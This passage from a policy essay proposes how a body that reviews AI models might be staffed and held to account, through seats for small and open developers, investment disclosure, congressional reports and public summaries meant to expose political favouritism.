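Small and open developers could help with that problem earlier if they had seats on the body that writes the rules. They would notice, for example, that requiring a company to monitor every user would rule out published weights. Venture capital firms shouldn't fill all the seats. Andreessen campaigns for "little tech" but, as Techdirt notes, has long served on Meta's board. Universities, volunteer maintainers and security researchers would bring different interests, and everyone on the body should have to disclose their investments. But these members would do little to restrain a president unless officials had to consult them before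 acting or explain afterwards why they hadn't.

Congress is better placed to watch for political misuse. Officials could send it a regular report listing each model they reviewed, how long they held it, what changes they requested, and which partners they accepted or refused. The secret parts could go to the intelligence committees. It would be hard to tell from one case that officials were delaying a president's critics, but the pattern might be obvious after ten. The congressional override that Conner suggests would also cover restrictions on open-weight models.

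A congressional majority loyal to the president might ignore a damaging report. Congress could require officials to publish a short version after 90 days, with only the secret details removed, so that competitors, journalists and voters could look for favouritism themselves.
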